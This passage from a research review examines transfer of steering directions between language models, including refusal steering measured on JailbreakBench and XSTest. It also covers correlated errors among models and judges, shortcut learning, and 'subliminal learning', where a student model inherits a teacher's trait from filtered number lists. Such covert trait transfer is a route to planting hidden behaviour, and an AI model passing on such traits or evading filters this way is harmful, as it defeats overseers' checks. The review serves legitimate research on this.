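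The map itself was also weakly constrained. Syed appears to have fitted it on activations from the same 115 prompts, taking one token from each, whereas Chen and colleagues used millions of tokens. Translating from Qwen to Llama requires 1,536 weights for each of Llama's 2,048 numbers. With so few examples, a map can fit the prompts almost perfectly and still be wrong about everything else. If X_s and X_t hold the two models' activations on the prompts, ridge regression gives

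translated direction = v X_sᵀ(X_s X_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹ X_t

where λ sets the penalty. Everything to the left of X_t works out to one weight per row of activations. The translated direction is therefore always a mixture of the target model's own activations on those prompts, whatever v is.

Syed also steered at each model's final layer. No later layer processes the change, so the vector acts by raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens. According to the paper, Syed steered only at the last token of the prompt, which would directly affect only the first token of the response. A long random vector could make the model start with a different word and then continue in prose. Comparing the first tokens of the steered responses would show whether this happened.

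Syed concludes that linear maps can't carry a specific correction between architectures and recommends trying non-linear ones. The evidence doesn't establish this, since Puri and colleagues used an orthogonal map, which is also linear, between two model families and easily beat random directions. A fairer test would fit the map on far more text, shorten the translated vectors to native length and repeat the controls. The translated directions might then have a specific effect or none at all.

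### Rebuilding a direction from 300 prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map. They give every model the same 300 "anchor" prompts and describe a direction by its cosine with the activation on each anchor. The resulting 300 numbers mean the same thing in every model. They average these lists over several source models and rebuild the direction in a new model as

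v_new = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀

where cᵢ is the average cosine for anchor i, and aᵢ is the new model's activation on that anchor, centred and scaled to length 1.

Kim and Han tested ten behaviours in models from five families. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because they chose each model's layer to maximise it. Some directions may also be mislabelled. The toxicity direction comes from comparing toxic online comments with news articles, so it could partly distinguish comments from news, and the same error would occur in every model.

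The steering tests used Mistral as the new model. The table shows the change between a push of −5 and a push of +5.

| Outcome | Rebuilt direction | Native direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, same source of prompts | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
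| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |
| Gender bias | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

The refusal result includes the controls that Syed's translated directions failed, and its test prompts were separate from those used to define the directions. Pushes of this size can do general damage, since even the random vector at +5 reduced Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 64% to 14%, but that vector barely affected refusal. However, Kim and Han used only one random vector, and they counted any response a safety classifier labelled safe as a refusal, so a harmless off-topic answer would count too. The failure on bias is little evidence about transfer, because bias didn't respond steadily even to native directions.

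The formula for v_new also suggests a less interesting explanation for the success with refusal. Eighty of the 300 anchors come from safety benchmarks, including XSTest. If the source models' refusal direction has high cosines with harmful anchors and low ones with film reviews, v_new is roughly Mistral's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The source models would then mainly serve to identify which prompts are harmful. Kim and Han could test this by removing the safety prompts from the anchors.

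Gemma was the exception. Its directions had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other families, and a classifier trained on the others identified the right behaviour 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The anchor coordinates may suit Gemma badly even if Gemma represents these behaviours much as the other models do, since Puri and colleagues translated concepts from a smaller Gemma 2 model to Llama with a fitted map.

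### From text to images inside one model

Copying a direction unchanged is more reasonable when both uses share weights. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that each generate both text and images. They used pairs of sentences to find a direction, such as happy versus sad, and added it while the model generated an image. They also found directions from images and added them during text generation.

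Recovery is how often a judge saw the intended change with the transferred direction, across a range of strengths, divided by how often the judge saw it with a direction found in the same medium. A recovery of 1 means the two worked equally well. Averaged over eight concepts, recovery was 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text. For left versus right, recovery was only 0.08 and 0.01, but those directions hardly worked even within one medium.

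A recovery above 1 often reflects a weak standard of comparison. In two of the models, directions found in images scored only 0.44 and 0.43 out of 1 on images, compared with 0.83 in the third. Recovery also compares directions over different ranges of strength. In the model Liquid, Zeng and colleagues tested image directions on images up to a strength of 0.5 and text directions up to 1.5, in each case going just past the point where outputs broke down. They used random directions only in a few side tests, where the real directions easily outperformed them.

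In the model Emu3.5, the text and image directions for cleanness were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.01), yet the text direction recovered 89% of the effect on images. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the output depends on both. For instance, if a model's output is the sum of two internal numbers, adding 1 to either raises the output by 1. A low cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they have different effects, even when they share a coordinate system.

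### Controls for a translated direction

The natural standard for a translated direction is a native one. If both fail, as with bias in Mistral, the behaviour may be hard to steer by this method, and there is little for the transfer test to measure. If only the native direction fails, as with French in Gemma, researchers need a better native direction before they report how much of its effect transferred.

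Steering with random directions shows what adding a vector of a given size does by itself. Researchers should try several, since the result in Syed's Gemma model depended on which random direction was used. They should draw some of these in the source model and pass them through the same map as the steering direction, because a map fitted on few prompts can only produce mixtures of the target model's activations on those prompts, and such mixtures may affect the target more than a random vector does.

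Directions for unrelated behaviours are a harder test than random vectors because they have the structure of real features and pass through the same map as the direction being tested. If a translated gardening direction suppresses insecure code as well as the translated misalignment direction does, the misalignment direction's effect isn't evidence about misalignment.

All of these comparisons need equal strength, meaning equal vector length after translation, not just the same α. It helps to report that length as a fraction of the typical activation's length, and to show results and a measure of text coherence at several strengths. The native direction should be tested at the same lengths. Random vectors matched in length only to the translated direction can show that a result is non-specific, as in Syed's study, but not whether the direction would have been specific at a lower strength.

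Held-out prompts matter at every stage, because researchers can otherwise fit the map, compute the direction and choose the strength to suit the same examples. Syed tested native directions on 12 new prompts and found that they reduced the number of responses with code in all four models, but did not test the translated directions on new prompts. A stricter test would fit the map on ordinary text, compute the direction from one set of prompts, choose the strength on a second and measure the behaviour on a third.

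## How independent the compared models are

How much evidence a second model adds depends on what it shares with the first. A steering direction that works in both Gemma and Llama seems to have passed a harder test than one that works in two sizes of Gemma. But the developers of Gemma and Llama probably used similar training methods and much of the same web text, some of which may have come from other language models. When researchers call two models "independently trained", they often mean only that each started from its own random weights.

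### What each comparison leaves shared

The table runs roughly from the most shared to the least.

| Second model | What it usually still shares with the first |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the same base model | Starting weights, coordinates and nearly all the training data |
| New seed | Data, architecture and training recipe |
| Another size in the same family | Data, tokenizer and most of the recipe |
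| New architecture, same data | Data and usually the training objective |
| Another developer's model | Much public text, and usually the transformer design |
| Different data and a different objective | Only general methods |

A model trained on another model's outputs has no fixed place in this ranking, because it can inherit some of what the first model learned even if its architecture and developer are different.

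Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found a similar ranking for image classifiers in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They compared 82 models with a standard ResNet-50, counting the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. For the main comparison they kept only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy couldn't explain the result. The models' errors overlapped most when only the random seed changed, and progressively less when the change was to the training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset, in that order.

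The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the models that differed most from the ResNet-50 tended to have both a new dataset and a new objective.

### Mistakes that language models share

Two accurate language models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are a better guide to how independent they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face.

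| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | 0.40 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 0.34 |

The last column subtracts the chance rate and divides by the largest excess possible. For HELM, that is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33).

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the developer. In their regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 percentage points more often, while having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, high accuracy adds 5 points, less than having the same developer (6.6) or the same base architecture (7.6).

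Two models in HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A researcher who judged independence by developer would have counted them as independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

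CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, if two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

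Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and, within each band, compared only models from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets they tried, and rose faster among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also compared a Falcon model built on the Mamba architecture to a Falcon transformer and to transformers from two other developers.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
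|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Among the base models, the two Falcon models were the most alike, even though they have different architectures. After instruction tuning, transformers from different developers agreed more than the two Falcon models did. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. The comparison is small and includes only one Mamba model, but it suggests that two chat models with the same architecture and different developers can be less independent than two with the same developer and different architectures.

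Both measures assume that an unrelated model would spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and both people and models pick them more often, so part of the excess agreement would probably remain between models that had nothing in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translated correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k voters with average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is

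k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

However many such models vote, they can't count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. A persistent artefact put the same kind of ceiling on the probability that a finding is real. The difficulty of the questions explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Some questions could still be hard for language models in particular, but that would be a sign that the models have something in common.

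These studies measure outputs, and networks with identical outputs can have different internals, so it doesn't follow that a feature found in nine language models has 2.2 models' worth of support. The relevant figure for interpretability is how often a wrong description of one model's feature also seems to fit another model. Researchers could estimate it by collecting descriptions that later tests refuted and checking how many had passed a transfer test.

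### The same answer to an open question

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, turned the answers into vectors with an embedding model, and measured their cosine similarity. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

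Those random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they are a poor baseline. Jiang and colleagues describe them as a reference for the scale, not a matched comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter baseline, using the original answers of 43 models. It pairs answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as for the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

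Schaeffer and colleagues still find an excess of pairs scoring above 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs did so, compared with 61.2% of the pairs in the original paper. But the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves, not that they copy one another.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. The number would be one if each model's answers resembled only its own other answers. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. Nobody knows what number to expect from 25 unrelated writers. The study also provides little evidence about capability, because its 25 main models were the strongest or largest in their families.

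Labeling the answers by idea gives clearer evidence of agreement. Of 2,150 answers about time from the 43 models, 90.2% compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, so the models may have learned it from the same human writing. The experiment has no answers from people to the same request, so it can't show whether the models are more uniform than their training text.

### The tag on the horse photographs

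Models trained on the same data can also learn the same wrong reason for a right answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner naming their source. One classifier, an older design that summarises local image patches instead of using a deep network, relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

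If several networks learned this shortcut, each would have and use a neuron that responds to the tag, and the label "horse detector" would be wrong in all of them, just as the medical label is wrong for the formal-prose feature.

But a model may not learn a shortcut even when its training data contains one. The other classifier was a pretrained deep network that the researchers fine-tuned on the same photographs. It relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected its answer. This difference between the classifiers drew the researchers' attention to the tag. But the deep network also used a shortcut of its own, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes.

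Neural networks also learn shortcuts of the first kind. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used network, VGG16, that recognises cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on many of ImageNet's carton pictures. Other networks trained on ImageNet could have learned the same shortcut. Models can also inherit shortcuts. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that when developers build many classifiers on one foundation model (a large model trained for general use), a flaw in that model can carry over to all of them.

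### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can sometimes acquire a trait from another model even though nobody copies the other model's trained weights and the training data never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes outputs "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

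A made-up network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The network's number output is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, which also raises its number output from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the same zeros is then trained only to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally until a = b = 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a different network whose preference for owls is a − b, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

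*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a general result that Cloud and colleagues proved. If the student and teacher share starting weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own training loss. In the number experiments, transfer largely required the student and teacher to have the same base model or very similar ones.

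Later experiments found exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common and trained thousands of students with different settings. A student counted as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Their permutation tests imply that chance would rarely push the success rate above about 5% in the comparisons below.

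| Student compared with teacher | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
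| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

No single shared property was necessary for a student to succeed, but sharing all of them made a large difference. Sharing starting weights didn't always matter most. Among OLMo models, 48% of students succeeded when they shared only the training text with the teacher, compared with 37% when they shared only the starting weights.

How often numbers appear can alone carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as the teacher's first numbers did. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

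Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on one million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to parts of the teacher's steering direction that are specific to one model.

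A student model can acquire a teacher's trait even when their base models were trained separately. In all eight configurations that *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested, a student from a separately trained base acquired the trait at least as well as one that shared the teacher's starting weights. The paper's explanation again points to data as the common cause, because models trained on similar data place similar tokens close together, and this shared layout lets the trait transfer.

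Training on ordinary prose seems to transfer traits between model families more easily than training on numbers, but not reliably. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher's answers to everyday instructions to pass on skill at counting letters. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained up to 32.5 percentage points. A student from another family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%, although direct training could raise its score to 80.9%.

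The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained every weight of Pythia-160M.

### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They gave three copies of a Qwen model a preference for owls and ran a chain of ten generations from each, passing on only digits and punctuation. The original teachers always named an owl when asked to choose an animal. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the untreated base model never did in 300 answers. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because most of their number lists passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

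The trait could also be present without appearing in the answers. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted along the owl direction on all 20 test prompts. For each chain, Vo and colleagues computed that direction from the teachers of the other two chains. It had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the direction from the chain's own teacher. The directions could be compared without a map between activation spaces because every generation in every chain started from a fresh copy of the same base model.

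The last models of the three chains share the direction because someone gave their ancestors the same preference, so finding it in all three isn't evidence about whether language models in general develop such a preference. A researcher who didn't know this history might count the models as three separate successes, especially since adding a student's shift to the base model can make it mention owls.

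Researchers can sometimes check whether one model was derived from another when this hasn't been disclosed. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests that compare two models' weights and distinguish related from unrelated models among 21 with the Llama-7B architecture. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that don't need the weights of the model being checked, but do need the training data of the model it may have been derived from. Comparing weights may not detect a model trained from scratch only on another model's outputs.

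### When agreement from the data is the finding

Whether shared data is a confound depends on the claim. For many questions, researchers hope to find agreement that comes from the data. Networks have comma neurons because text has commas, and a study of what networks learn from human writing would lose its subject if it excluded everything the writing caused. Huh and colleagues' case for convergence also depends on models learning about the same world.

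It isn't a confound for the claim that a structure is present, whatever put the structure there.

A lack of independence between the compared models is a confound if the researcher argues that a feature must be useful because it keeps recurring, but not if the researcher claims that a network uses the feature and tests this by changing the activations.

Shared data is a serious confound for the description, because horses and tags occur together in the training data of every network trained on those pictures. Training another network on different photographs would help, but changing the test inputs is often enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a picture of a Ferrari with a tag on it.

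Whether the compared models are independent enough to show that other models have the structure depends on which other models the researcher means. Five networks trained from different seeds on one collection of text are a fair sample of networks trained on that collection, but weak evidence about networks trained on other data. A researcher who wants to make the broader claim has to test some networks trained on other data.
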